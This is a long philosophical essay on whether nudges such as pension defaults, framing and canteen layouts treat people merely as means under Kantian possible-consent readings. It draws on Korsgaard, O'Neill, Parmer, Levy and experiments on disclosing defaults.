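The possible consent reading seems to condemn some deceptions that hardly anyone minds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a man planning a surprise party for his wife lies to his sister-in-law about where he will be that afternoon, because she could never keep the secret. He uses her to calm his wife's suspicions, and the sister-in-law has no opportunity to refuse.

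In another of its examples, from Parfit, a criminal named Brown will kill an innocent witness unless he believes a certain lie. You can save her only by telling her the lie and letting her pass it on, since she would be unconvincing if she knew it was false. Your lie makes it impossible for her to consent to your using her, but it seems wrong to say that you have used her merely as a means.

The encyclopedia suggests the reply that both women can rationally share your end, since the sister-in-law has nothing against the party and the witness wants to live. This is sensible, but defenders of the possible consent reading can't use it. Korsgaard says it doesn't matter whether the victim of a lie would have approved of its purpose, and the comparison with the stolen vote depends on that claim. Anyone who thinks the women's approval does matter here is already using something like the rational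 consent reading.

Korsgaard replies that the Formula of Humanity is an ideal from which we may depart when dealing with evil. The murderer at the door is trying to use your honesty as a tool, so you may lie to him in self-defence. The witness is not doing this, but Brown has created the sort of evil circumstances in which Korsgaard thinks we may fall short of the ideal. She still thinks it appropriate to regret doing so. In a case from *Lying, Deception and Kant*, a woman hiding in the bushes from a man with a shotgun props up her hat on a stick a yard away so that he will aim at it. She has deceived him, but it seems excessive to expect her to regret it.

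There is nothing evil about a birthday party either. Korsgaard might accept that the lie falls short of the ideal. She discusses a philanthropist who pretends to be conducting a survey to find suitable people to give his money to, and she calls his method tricky and underhanded although his purpose is good. A better defence of the party appeals to consent to a practice instead of to the particular lie. If the family regularly mislead one another about birthdays, the sister-in-law knows this and could have asked them to leave her out of it. To defend secret nudges in the same way, an employer would have to show that his workers know about the practice and could object to it.

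### The hikers and the appeal to rights

The hikers who secretly follow a stranger down a mountain raise a different problem. They are young men on their first trip to the Rocky Mountains, out of water late in the afternoon and unsure of the way down. They recognise a man who parked near them that morning. They could tell him that they are following him, but they are embarrassed and take care to stay out of sight. By hiding, they prevent him from choosing whether to help them get down safely. Are they therefore using him merely as a means?

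Korsgaard's two questions have different answers here. The man can't choose whether to contribute to the hikers' end, which counts against the hikers. But their plan doesn't depend on his ignorance, at least if he would have walked on down anyway. They are hiding to spare themselves embarrassment, much as an employer might leave an explanation off a form because it would look awkward.

Papadaki's *Treating Others Merely as Means* (2016) defends the possible consent account against Kerstein's objections. Under an amended principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia draws from her work, preventing someone from choosing whether to contribute treats him merely as a means only if he has a *right* not to be prevented. A man on a public mountain probably has no right to decide who follows his route, so hikers who follow it have not wronged him.

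The amendment makes the argument from concealment more plausible, but the argument now needs the premise that the person has a right to know about the influence. A patient has a strong claim to know the risks of his operation, and a worker probably has a strong claim to know about a fee her employer collects for her pension. It is much less clear that a diner has a right to know why the salad comes first. The encyclopedia's objection is that we now need a theory of rights before we can say who is merely using whom, which may be more than Korsgaard or Kant intended.

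Fahmy argues that a police officer who arrests a suspect isn't using him merely as a means, even though the suspect can't prevent the arrest by refusing. Fahmy concludes that a person's consent matters only where it could release the agent from a duty owed to her. Suppose a tax office words its reminders so that more people pay what they already owe. It doesn't need their permission to collect the tax, so they could complain at most about the wording. An employer has no such authority when it enrols workers in a voluntary plan.

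### Too narrow and too wide

Kleingeld argues that neither O'Neill nor Korsgaard has drawn the line in the right place. Against Korsgaard, she imagines someone who kills a healthy man and uses his organs to save five other people. The nature of this action does not make consent impossible. A radical altruist could agree to it, and we would still describe it as using his organs to save five people and thereby killing him. So Korsgaard's test seems to imply that the killer does not use his victim merely as a means, even when the victim refuses. (On Kleingeld's own account he does, because he doesn't make the use depend on actual consent.)

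Kahn replies that for Korsgaard the agent's maxim determines what kind of action it is. A surgeon who would stop if the man refused is not doing the same thing as one who would go ahead regardless. Korsgaard's remark that "You cannot wrest from me what I freely give to you" supports him, since a man who gives up his organs voluntarily does not have them wrested from him. The reply succeeds, but it means that we can't judge an action from the outside. Two employers can use the same default form even though only one of them would let a worker opt out if she asked.

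Kleingeld objects that O'Neill's test counts too many cases as using someone merely as a means. Suppose you have a maxim of never helping anyone, and you let a man drown while he cries out for help. He can't agree to your maxim, so by O'Neill's definition you are using him merely as a means. But you aren't using him at all, and Kant denies that someone who refuses to help others is using them merely as means. The natural fix is to apply the test only to people the agent is using. O'Neill would then have to stop defining mere use in terms of maxims alone, but she could keep everything she says about deception and coercion.

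### Steering that nobody hides

A video app could fully meet the demand for knowledge. Suppose it tells every user, each time she opens it, that it picks videos to keep her watching for as long as possible and earns money from her attention. A switch on the same screen turns this off. One user reads and understands the message but leaves the switch alone. She means to stop at ten o'clock, but most nights she keeps watching until one.

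The company has not deceived her, and its method does not depend on her ignorance, because the app holds her attention even though she knows exactly what it is doing. She could prevent all of it with one tap. Nothing here seems to make her consent impossible in O'Neill's or Korsgaard's sense.

By Korsgaard's standard, the user doesn't lack the *power* to refuse just because she finds the app hard to put down. Assent must be impossible, not just psychologically unlikely, and she does stop on some nights. If difficulty were enough, we would have to say how much, and whether a baker who lets the smell of bread drift into the street also takes away people's power to refuse.

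A person may also consent too readily. Kahn observes that a servile person might consent to being a mere means to someone else's ends. If the user has come to think that her evenings don't matter much, she may accept the app's terms without hesitation, and her consent would still pass a test based only on whether she *could* refuse.

Korsgaard does have grounds for objecting to the app. She writes that any attempt to control another person's actions by means other than an appeal to her reason treats her as a mere means. By that principle, the app treats the user as a mere means if it holds her attention without giving her any reason to keep watching. But this objection is about how the app affects her reasoning, and it would stand even if she could easily refuse.

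## Does disclosing a nudge make consent possible?

If people can't consent to a nudge because they don't know about it, the obvious remedy is to tell them. A canteen could put up a sign, and an employer could explain the default on the enrolment form. Whether this makes consent possible depends on what people learn, when they learn it and what they can do about it. Disclosure might also stop a nudge from working, in which case nobody would bother to disclose it.

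### What to disclose, and when

Anna could tell her workers that there is a default, that she wants them to save, that people tend to keep the option they start with, or that she chose the default. She could disclose any of these facts without the others. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviews the experiments on disclosure and cites a count of nine aspects of nudges that researchers have disclosed. He proposes that, to guard against manipulation, people need to know at least that a nudge is meant to influence them and towards what.

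To consent to a nudge, people should also know who placed it and what that person gains from it. Ben could truthfully write that his default is meant to raise savings, but leave out the fee he collects. Knowing how the nudge works usually matters less, since a worker can opt out without knowing why people stick with defaults. But if she underestimates how strong this tendency is, she may put off opting out and never do it.

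It also matters when people can notice a nudge. *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness* (Ivanković and Engelen, 2019) distinguishes nudges that people can see before they take effect, such as the fly at Schiphol, from those that people notice only afterwards, such as fake potholes painted on a road to slow drivers down. A driver has already braked by the time she realises that the pothole is only paint, so her first chance to refuse the nudge is the next time she encounters it.

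The value of late disclosure depends on whether the person can still undo the result. If a worker can leave the pension plan and get her money back, telling her after a month may be nearly as good as telling her on the first day. Disclosure doesn't help a patient if his family discovers after his death that the hospital's form had a do-not-resuscitate default. People may also think worse of whoever set the nudge if they learn about it after choosing, as they did in two of the experiments that Michaelsen reviews.

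Ivanković and Engelen think that fake potholes before a dangerous bend can be justified without disclosure, because lives are at stake. They may be right, but that would mean saving lives matters more than getting the driver's consent, not that she was able to give it.

### How visible must each nudge be?

Ivanković and Engelen build on the work of the philosopher Luc Bovens, who distinguishes transparency about a *type* of nudge from transparency about each *token*, or instance. A government is transparent about the type if it announces that it arranges food in public canteens to encourage healthy eating. It is transparent about each token if it also puts a notice next to every counter it has rearranged.

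Bovens finds the general announcement too weak, because a government could not make subliminal messages acceptable by admitting that it uses them. But a notice for every nudge seems excessive. The way options are arranged influences us nearly all the time, and nobody expects a reminder of every law that affects what is on a shop's shelves. Bovens therefore proposes a standard in between. A watchful person must be able to identify the intention behind the choice architecture, even if nobody actually has, and to blow the whistle if the government oversteps its mandate.

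Pelle Hansen and Andreas Jespersen use a similar idea to separate manipulative nudges from others. They call a nudge transparent if the person can recognise both the behaviour it aims at and the means it uses. The "look right" signs painted on British streets are clearly transparent. A surgeon's survival figure usually isn't, because the patient has no reason to wonder how else the surgeon might have put it. Hansen and Jespersen separately ask whether a nudge works mainly through reflection or through automatic reactions. A photograph of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet provokes an automatic reaction, but any smoker can see what it is for.

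Transparency of this kind is a good test for trickery but a poor one for pressure. A physician who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug is open about his aim and method, but he is still manipulating her on the pressure account of manipulation.

Bovens's standard is more or less demanding depending on how watchful a person has to be. Ivanković and Engelen consider several answers. If we mean ordinary people as they are, the standard rules out most framing and many canteen layouts, because few people detect them. If we expect everyone to become good at spotting nudges, far more nudges pass, but people would need extensive training and constant attention. They would also lose one of the benefits of nudges, not having to think hard about every small choice. If it's enough for a few experts to keep watch, everyone else depends on their warnings.

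Ivanković and Engelen prefer what they call a democratic conception, in which citizens should be able to notice nudges whose purposes they disagree with, but needn't notice every nudge. This requires some education about how nudges work, a public register of government nudges, and democratic approval of those nudges.

In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt (2017) defends a similar standard for a different reason. He is concerned with *alien control*. A person is under alien control when another party has the power to influence her life and she does not control that power. Schmidt borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which someone who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to his sweet cupboard but can get it back at a day's notice. The partner can keep him from the sweets, but he is not under alien control because he still controls that power.

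Schmidt argues that citizens can control a government's power to nudge in much the same way, provided that power is transparent and under democratic control. They must be able to detect each nudge and understand its purpose "with not unreasonable effort". He thinks most nudges would meet this condition at least as well as other policies do. Car safety rules, drug approvals and European farm subsidies affect what people can buy, and most shoppers would find them harder to understand than a default. He adds that public nudging can help contain the power of private companies, which nudge people without such control.

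The possible consent reading needs a more individual standard. Schmidt points out that control and consent are different, since a man who gave up the key for good would have consented but lost control. Conversely, a citizen may share in democratic control over a nudge without ever having had a chance to refuse it herself. If a watchdog exposes the nudge, that shows the watchdog could have refused it, but a diner who never heard about it still had no chance to.

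So the person being nudged must be able to recognise this particular nudge and its aim, with reasonable effort and in time to refuse. A general announcement is too weak because she may not recognise the nudge when she meets it. But nobody has to make sure that she notices every nudge, because this reading requires only that she had the opportunity. A diner who walks past a clear sign without reading it had that opportunity, while one who would have to look up a government register while queuing for lunch hardly did.

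This standard rules out useful nudges that ordinary people can't detect, unless someone discloses them. Ivanković and Engelen want to avoid this result, but it is a much smaller problem if nudges still work after disclosure.

### Do nudges work best in the dark?

Bovens suspected that nudges typically "work best in the dark", and that the more specific the disclosure, the less effective they would be. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff gives two reasons to expect this. People who discover that someone is steering them may resent it and resist, or they may see through the technique so that it no longer affects them.

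In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this on advance directives, documents that record which treatments a person wants if she becomes too ill to say. They recruited 758 Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers by email, with an average age of about 50. (Their article also gives the number as 1,027.) Participants filled in a hypothetical directive covering five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes. On some forms the researchers had already ticked the answers that prolong life, and on others the answers that favour comfort.

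Some participants learned about the defaults before starting, including that other people were getting the opposite ones. The rest learned this only after finishing. Everyone then filled in the form again with nothing ticked in advance. The table gives the percentage who chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

| | Comfort default | Prolonging default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, not told beforehand | 46.9 | 30.2 | 16.7 |
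| First form, told beforehand | 50.7 | 41.2 | 9.5 |
| Second form with no default, told after the first | 47.3 | 36.3 | 11.0 |

The default still affected people who knew about it, but the effect was about two-fifths smaller. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that policymakers can be open about nudges "with little diminution in the impact", which is a generous reading of their figures. Among people who knew beforehand, the effect was statistically significant for the average of the five treatments, but dialysis was the only individual treatment for which it was significant. The defaults had no effect on a broader question about the overall goal of care, perhaps because people had firmer views about it. More than three-quarters of each group chose comfort.

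Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) gave 498 students in Rotterdam and Hamburg €10 each and asked how much of it they wanted to spend on buying carbon emission permits so that nobody could use them. A control group typed an amount into an empty box. The others saw a button for giving €8 and another for choosing a different amount.

The control group gave €1.82 on average, and students who saw the €8 default without any explanation gave €2.95. Students who were told that the default might influence their decision gave €3.04, those told that it was meant to encourage higher contributions gave €2.92, and those told both gave €2.85. None of the differences between these four default groups was statistically significant. Students more prone to resist pressure didn't respond differently to the disclosures.

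This is good evidence that disclosure doesn't destroy the effect of such a default, but weaker evidence that disclosure makes no difference. Only about 40 students saw each message that mentioned the purpose. For the message about influence, Bruns and colleagues calculated a 79 per cent chance of detecting a change of about €1.15, which is roughly the whole effect of the default, so they could easily have missed a drop of half that size.

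Most of the other experiments in Michaelsen's review also found no significant change, including two field studies that encouraged healthy food choices by moving products. But when Gråd and colleagues used a default to encourage people to give part of a 50-cent bonus to charity, disclosure cut the share who gave from 62 to 50 per cent. Several studies by Paunov and colleagues found that at least one disclosure message made people *more* likely to go along with the default. *Transparent by choice* reports the same for online defaults when whoever sets them discloses them proactively.

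One of Paunov's messages had its own effect, which was nominally larger than the default's. So a disclosure can itself act as a nudge. If Anna writes "We want you to have a comfortable retirement" on her form, she may be both disclosing her aim and making a sales pitch.

On this evidence, Bovens was probably wrong about most defaults. There are only a few experiments on other kinds of nudge. The ones Michaelsen lists cover social norms, moral appeals and the order or placement of products. They don't cover decoys such as the £400 bottle of wine, where we would most expect disclosure to spoil the effect.

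If a default still works after disclosure, it doesn't depend on concealment, so the argument from concealment doesn't show that people cannot consent to it. But the experiments don't justify an employer's silence when he keeps quiet because he expects his workers to opt out if they knew about the default. He is relying on their ignorance even if most would have kept the default.

### Why a disclosed nudge might still work

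People may stick with a disclosed default because they agree with it, because they haven't taken in the notice, or because they can't resist the nudge. Schmidt expects agreement to be the most common reason. He imagines a restaurant whose burger comes with salad unless you ask for fries. If you really want fries, you recognise the nudge and order them anyway. But when his employer enrolled him in a pension by default, he recognised the nudge, thought about old age and stayed enrolled.

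Agreement of this kind can't fully explain the results for advance directives. Loewenstein and colleagues assigned the forms at random, so both groups should have started with much the same preferences. Yet people who knew about the defaults chose comfort almost 10 percentage points more often when it was already ticked. Some of them must have given an answer they wouldn't have given on the other form.

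Perhaps these people had no strong preference, or came to agree with the default on the form. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the default may have changed how people thought about the choice, and that mental laziness and a desire to be consistent may also have played a part. The effort of changing a ticked box can't be the whole explanation, because the effect carried over to the second form, where everyone had to answer afresh.

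Many participants may well not pay attention to the disclosure. Michaelsen reports several studies in which only about half of the participants, or fewer, could answer simple multiple-choice questions about it. In two studies by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of people noticed without any help that an option was preselected, and a notice raised this only to almost 60 per cent. People can also notice a nudge without being told about it. In another experiment, 71 per cent of students noticed an undisclosed default. In both cases, the groups with and without disclosure may know much the same things, which could explain why they behave alike.

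Someone who overlooks a clear notice still had a chance to refuse. But if half the readers misunderstand a notice, it probably isn't clear. *Transparent by choice* describes current practice online as filling the screen with convoluted legal information. A website's lawyers can cite this information, but most visitors learn very little from it.

Experimenters could do more to tell these explanations apart. They could randomly assign people clearer or vaguer notices and check what they understood. If the nudge gets weaker as understanding improves, inattention was part of the reason it worked. They could also ask people what they want some weeks before the nudge. If people who understand the notice and had a settled preference against the default still stay with it, we should suspect that they find the nudge hard to resist, unless they have changed their minds and can say why. Experimenters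 could also make it easier to leave. If many people then left quickly, that would suggest that the effort of leaving had kept them in.

The carbon experiment hints that disclosure may not be enough. Among the students who read that the default might influence them, only 8 per cent pressed the €8 button, but 74 per cent gave something, compared with 52 per cent in the control group. The €8 default apparently influenced many students who turned it down. Bruns and colleagues think it may have worked partly as an anchor, a number that people start from and then adjust.

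### A refusal that works

Yashar Saghai, whom Ivanković and Engelen discuss, says that a nudge is easily resistible if the person can become aware of it and inhibit the inclination it triggers. Disclosure helps the person become aware of the nudge but may not help them inhibit the inclination. Suppose the surgeon tells her patient that she gave him the 90 per cent survival figure because it makes people more willing to have the operation. He may still feel reassured, and he can't tell how much of that feeling to discount. One experiment found that framing effects persist "even among careful thinkers".

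Other influences are easier to resist. Ivanković and Engelen mention a study by Amir and Ariely in which telling people to reflect carefully helped them overcome attempts to exploit their unreflective reasoning. So we have to consider each kind of nudge separately.

Disclosure tells a person what is being done to her, but she cannot consent unless she can also refuse. If a broadcaster announced each subliminal message just before showing it, and the messages worked, a viewer who could not look away would be like the mugger's victim, who knows what is happening but cannot refuse. For consent to be possible, the viewer needs both notice and a workable way to refuse.

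Schmidt and Engelen (2020), in *The ethics of nudging*, argue that most nudges are easy to resist, since they change only a few people's behaviour. They write that a canteen nudge that raises apple consumption by 10 per cent counts as a success, even though 90 per cent of customers resist or ignore it. They concede that a nudge that worked on nearly everyone would raise doubts about whether people could resist it.

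But a small average effect doesn't show that a nudge is easy to resist. A drug that puts only one patient in ten to sleep may still be impossible for that patient to resist. Many of the customers who "resist or ignore" the nudge may dislike apples, or may have meant to buy one anyway. We need to know whether the few who took an apple because of the nudge could have done otherwise, and the average doesn't show this.

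It is harder to say how easy refusing has to be. Thaler and Sunstein require nudges to be easy and cheap to avoid, but Korsgaard's test requires only that refusal be possible. Taken literally, her test would let Ben disclose everything, including his fee, and then make any worker who wants to leave the plan post a signed letter, because anyone can do that even if it is a nuisance.

But Korsgaard's test also rules out actions that succeed only because the other person is powerless, which gives us a better way to judge Ben's letter. If he demands it because he expects workers who want to leave to give up, his plan depends on their being unable to refuse. Anna can check her own plan by asking whether she would mind if workers could leave with a single click. She wouldn't, because she never wanted to keep anyone who had decided to go, but Ben would, because he loses a fee each time someone leaves.

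## Does influence that skips deliberation also skip consent?

Some nudges seem to work without the person thinking about her choice at all, but she could still have consented to them. Consenting to an influence on a choice is different from reasoning about the choice, and a person can do either without the other.

Suppose Nora wants to smoke less and asks her flatmate to hide her cigarettes. With no packet on the table in the evenings, she often doesn't think of smoking at all. Her flatmate is influencing what she does without engaging her reasoning about whether to smoke. Yet Nora has clearly consented to this influence, because she thought carefully about the arrangement, knows what it is for, and can end it by asking for her cigarettes back.

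If the flatmate had hidden the cigarettes without being asked, Nora's evenings would have gone much the same way, but she would not have consented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation describes a similar case, in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. According to the entry, it is plausible that Irving does nothing wrong on balance, but also that he should have preferred another way of helping her if there was one. What Nora's flatmate did is easier to justify, because Nora asked for this kind of help.

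An influence can also work entirely through a person's reasoning without her consent. The same entry gives the example of someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has the right to decide for herself and has made clear she doesn't want to hear them.

Deliberation and consent are easy to confuse because people often notice an influence while thinking about a choice. A diner weighing carrots against fries may wonder why the carrots are in front. If she takes the carrots without thinking, she misses that chance to object, so any consent must be given on some other occasion, as Nora's was. Most canteen customers have never had another occasion to consent.

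### The charge that nudges bypass reason

In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) quotes two influential versions of the bypassing charge. Luc Bovens writes that when we are subject to the mechanisms that nudges rely on, "we are not fully in control of our actions". Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch say that nudging that isn't rational persuasion reduces people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation.

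Both versions rely on a popular theory that divides thinking into two types. Type one processes are fast, effortless, usually unconscious and inflexible, while type two processes are slow, conscious and deliberate. If only type two processes count as reasoning, a nudge that works through type one processes bypasses reasoning.

Thaler and Sunstein largely accept this picture. Parmer notes that they compare people who rely on mental shortcuts to Homer Simpson rather than Mr Spock. Thaler and Sunstein disagree with their critics mainly about whether choice architects may take advantage of these shortcuts.

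Some writers even build the charge into their definition of a nudge, for example by saying that nudges exploit people's cognitive deficiencies. Parmer objects that we should find out how nudges work before deciding whether the processes involved are rational.

### Levy's reply that nudges give reasons

The philosopher Neil Levy rejects the premise, shared by critics and defenders of nudging, that nudges bypass reasoning. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, he argues that well-designed nudges make relevant considerations salient, and so present reasons to mental mechanisms whose function is to respond to reasons of that kind.

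In an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Levy describes reasoning as, roughly, the capacity to respond appropriately to information. Fast processes often do this well. Someone who jumps back from a long thin object on a path, without checking whether it is a snake or a stick, has responded sensibly to what he saw. Levy also cites evidence that people treat a default as an implicit recommendation, and he thinks a speaker's choice of wording conveys information too. Sometimes reflection leads to worse choices, as when expert handball players have time to think.

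Levy admits that fast processes can cause mistakes, but points out that slow ones can too. Consider the argument that all elephants have big ears and Dumbo has big ears, so Dumbo is an elephant. Many people accept this invalid argument because they know its conclusion is true. Nobody concludes from such mistakes that offering arguments is disrespectful. Levy thinks a nudge is disrespectful in the same circumstances as an argument, such as when someone designs it to mislead.

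This is a good reply to the claim that nudges *always* bypass reason. It also gives us a new complaint about Ben, because if his workers take the pension default as advice, he is advising them without mentioning his fee.

But defaults can't work only as recommendations. In the experiment on advance directives, some people knew that others were getting the opposite default. They had little reason to read the ticked box as advice, but it still influenced them.

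Parmer raises a more general difficulty. A tobacco advertisement can draw attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy would say that the viewer's reasoning mechanism is misfiring. To assess that answer, we need to know what the mechanism does when it works properly, not just that it is fast and effortless.

Levy makes a narrower claim about what he calls "nudges to reason", which change people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence. *Nudges in a post-truth world* discusses choosing the source of a correction so that it doesn't strengthen the mistaken belief. A critic could object that evidence has the same weight whoever presents it, so choosing the messenger influences people through something other than reason. Geoff Keeling argued that Levy had not shown that such nudges respect autonomy. Levy (2017) replied in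 *Nudges to reason* that at most they *may* threaten it when used in certain ways.

Even if Levy is right, giving someone a reason is different from getting her consent. A reader who accepts a true claim from a newspaper she trusts may be reasoning well, but she hasn't agreed to let a health ministry choose to publish the claim there because she trusts the newspaper.

### The nudge, being nudged and the nudged action

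Parmer tries to describe the mental processes more precisely. He thinks nudges work through people's disposition to decide by heuristics, simple rules based on only a few considerations. One such rule is "If you can't make an informed decision with the information you have, do nothing." Another is to take the first option that is good enough. Parmer then distinguishes three things that are all called "nudging", and the pension default shows how they differ.

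- **The nudge** is a feature of the situation that makes it possible to use the heuristic. Anna's default is a nudge for workers who are disposed to do nothing when they feel uninformed, because it gives them a way of doing nothing.
- **Being nudged** happens when the disposition is triggered. A worker is nudged when she concludes that she doesn't know enough about pensions to choose.
- **The nudged action** happens when she acts on the heuristic, in this case by leaving the form alone.

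A nudge can be present without the person being nudged. The economist at Anna's firm may be disposed to follow the same rule, but she isn't nudged because she thinks she knows plenty about pensions. A person can also be nudged without performing the nudged action, as when another worker feels uninformed but opts out anyway because he needs the money for rent.

Each of these workers still reasons, assessing what they know and deciding what to do about it. Parmer therefore thinks the serious worry is whether people reason *well* when nudged. He requires that the heuristic be a good rule for the situation and that the person be able to depart from it when she sees reason to.

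Simple rules can be surprisingly good. One is to count the features in favour of an option, subtract those against, and ignore how much each one matters. Parmer cites findings that this can predict the quality of an option better than multiple regression, a statistical method that estimates a weight for each feature. The rule does better as the features become more numerous and more closely correlated. Keeping a default is also sensible if an expert chose it as a recommendation. A rule that required us to consider everything relevant wouldn't be a good one for us, because we couldn't follow it.

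But some heuristics are bad rules even when they give good results. Candidates listed first on a ballot tend to get slightly more votes. Suppose this happens because some people vote for the first name. If asked, they would probably deny that being listed first is a reason to vote for anyone. Parmer thinks this would still be a bad rule for them if, unknown to them, the better candidates came first.

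The second condition, flexibility, also depends on what a person takes her reasons to be. A canteen customer who usually takes the first acceptable dessert might walk on because she expects something much better further along. Or she might suspect that the manager has put the most profitable desserts first, and conclude that coming first is no reason to choose a dessert. Parmer calls the second kind of reason exclusionary, because it removes a consideration instead of outweighing it.

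The customer can have that second thought only if she has some idea of what the manager is trying to do. If he hides his motive, she may reason flawlessly from what she knows and still lack the fact that would have made her set the rule aside. So concealment can make a person's decision worse even when the nudge engages her reasoning.

Parmer says that, as far as he knows, nobody has directly tested whether seeing a reason to do otherwise interrupts a nudge. De Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021) review the evidence in *Nudgeability* and conclude that people cannot be nudged into something they do not want. This is encouraging, but it mainly concerns people who already have a preference. It is weaker evidence about a customer who has no favourite dessert but would distrust the manager if she knew more about him.

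Flexibility also falls short of consent. The worker who opted out to pay his rent may never have noticed the default. De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that a nudge can be easy to resist without being transparent, and he seems to be an example. But if he didn't know about the nudge, he was only turning down the pension when he opted out.

### The surgeon who says "four out of five"

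Parmer's opening example is a surgeon who wants to remove a cancerous growth from a patient's throat. The operation might fail, and either way the patient will need a feeding tube for a long time and face a painful recovery. The surgeon will tell him all this, but she suspects he will give the tube and the pain too much weight. She can say that four out of five comparable patients are cancer-free for at least five years, or that one in five continues to suffer from the cancer. She has good reason to think he is more likely to agree if she says the first.

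Whether her wording bypasses his reasoning depends on how it affects him. He may take it as advice, thinking she wouldn't sound so hopeful if she had doubts about the operation. If so, he has understood her correctly, because she does recommend it. He could also discount her advice if he learned the hospital paid her for each operation. He may be reasoning well by Parmer's conditions.

But perhaps the words "cancer-free" cheer him up, and he stops thinking about the tube. If he would have refused after hearing the other figure, and can't say why the wording should matter, then the wording bypassed his deliberation. Or he may hear "four out of five" as "*at least* four out of five". Then a true sentence has given him a false belief about his chances, which is closer to trickery than to bypassing.

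The patient would sign the same form in each case, so his signature doesn't show whether the wording affected his decision. The surgeon could find out more by giving him the second figure too and asking him to explain his choice. If he changes his mind, his first answer probably depended on the wording. The surgeon already suspects this if she is afraid to mention the second figure.

*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* argues that a patient's consent is generally valid even when a framing effect influenced it. If this is correct, his signature allows the surgeon to operate, but it doesn't cover her wording. He could have consented to that as well, for example by telling her beforehand, "Put it in whatever way will give me courage."

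Framing can also take the place of reasoning that isn't working. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a severely depressed patient who finds it hard to make a decision that her own considered judgment supports. Her doctor frames the options so that she makes it. Gorin says the doctor manipulates the patient but does nothing wrong, partly because the patient's own reasons support the decision. If the patient had asked for this framing while well, she would be in the same position as Nora. If she hadn't, the doctor could appeal to what she had reason to want, but not to her agreement.

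### Manipulating people through good reasoning

Even a nudge that meets all of Parmer's conditions may be manipulative. He imagines a grocer who puts high-profit snacks at the entrance and low-profit ones by the tills. The high-profit snacks cost about the same but are worse. Many customers sensibly take the first snack that is good enough. They could walk on if they saw a reason to, but they see none. So they reason well and end up with the worse snack because the grocer planned it that way.

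The grocer's plan relies on his customers' reasoning, so he doesn't need to impair it. Parmer adds that the plan works better when customers act on motives that are really their own, since they are then less likely to reconsider. He concludes that the grocer leaves their ability to guide themselves intact and uses it to undermine their autonomy in some other way.

Gorin's examples from politics involve no heuristics. In one, a presidential candidate named Jones quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives, although he is very sceptical of it. His strategy depends on them inferring that he shares their outlook and treating this as a reason to vote for him. One could still say that Jones subverts their reasoning, since he leads them to a false conclusion about himself.

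That reply doesn't work for Gorin's other candidate, Green. She cares only about global warming but knows that she can't win on it. She adopts the most popular position on every other issue, argues for it persuasively and wins. Then she aggressively pursues environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies are the right ones. Her voters therefore acted on good arguments for good policies, yet she still seems to have manipulated them.

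The possible consent reading explains what is wrong here. Although Green did not bypass her voters' reasoning, she gave them no chance to agree or refuse to help her carry out her climate programme, because she kept its importance to herself and her plan depended on their not knowing.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo thinks that manipulators use a person's capacity to act for reasons. That capacity is central to what Kant means by humanity, and Green uses it for her own purposes. If Renzo is right, manipulating people through their reasoning may be a *clearer* case of mere use than bypassing it. He extends this to benevolent manipulators because they impose an end on someone, even if that end is that person's own happiness. This is harder to accept, for the same reason it was hard to say that Anna uses her workers.

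### Open or covert, reasoned or unreasoned

An influence is open or covert depending on what the person knows about it, and reasoned or unreasoned depending on how it affects her choice. All four combinations are possible. The common view that transparent nudges respect people's rational agency, while covert ones use people merely as means, treats these two distinctions as one.

| | Works through her reasoning | Works without it |
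|---|---|---|
| **Open** | Anna gives her workers a signed leaflet explaining why she thinks they should save | Nora's flatmate hides her cigarettes at her request |
| **Covert** | Green argues for popular policies to gain power for an unpopular one | A man gets out of a play by stirring up his companion's compulsion to check the stove |

In the last example, which Gorin discusses, the man has grudgingly agreed to go to the theatre with his companion. Halfway there, he sets off her compulsion, she turns back, and they miss the play, as he intended. She has decided to go, and he makes her unable to act on that decision.

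On the possible consent reading, the important difference is between the rows, which separate open influence from hidden influence. Nora can consent to what her flatmate does, even though it works without her reasoning. Green's plan does work through her voters' reasoning, but they can't consent to it. Openness isn't enough for consent, though, since a smoker can't refuse to see a warning photograph that is on every packet.

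If respecting rational agency means appealing to a person's reason, the important difference is between the columns. Korsgaard's principle is that we treat people as mere means when we try to control them by anything other than an appeal to reason. This seems to count against Nora's flatmate, which is odd because Nora used her own reason to set up the arrangement. The principle is more plausible if the appeal to reason can happen in advance.

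The common view is partly right, because openness about an influence usually helps people reason well. A person who knows about an influence can take it into account, like the customer who distrusts the dessert counter. But openness doesn't guarantee good reasoning, and people can reason well without it.

### The driver who cannot say no

A person may know all about an influence and reason well, yet be unable to refuse. In *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, Kahn discusses an example from Samuel Kerstein. A passenger asks a taxi driver to take him to the airport. Unknown to the passenger, someone has hypnotised the driver into an unshakable conviction that he can't refuse any request. The passenger hides nothing, and the driver knows the route and the fare.

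Kerstein thinks this is a counterexample to the possible consent reading, because the driver can't refuse and yet the passenger doesn't seem to use him merely as a means. Kahn replies that this is a problem only for a patient-centred test. O'Neill and Korsgaard use an agent-centred test, which depends on the passenger's maxim. If the passenger would have found another taxi had the driver objected, his maxim leaves room for a refusal, and he passes the test.

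Kahn adds that on Kleingeld's account the passenger does merely use the driver, because the driver's apparent agreement isn't genuine. This may not follow, since the passenger may well make the ride conditional on the driver's genuine consent, as Kleingeld requires, and mistakenly believe the driver has given it.

Now suppose the passenger notices that the driver agrees to everything and asks him for a free ride to another city. Or suppose the taxi company hired the hypnotist so that its drivers would never turn down a fare. The driver still cannot refuse, but the passenger and the company are now relying on his inability, so they fail the agent-centred test. We need the patient-centred test to recognise that the driver needs help, and the agent-centred test to decide whom to blame.

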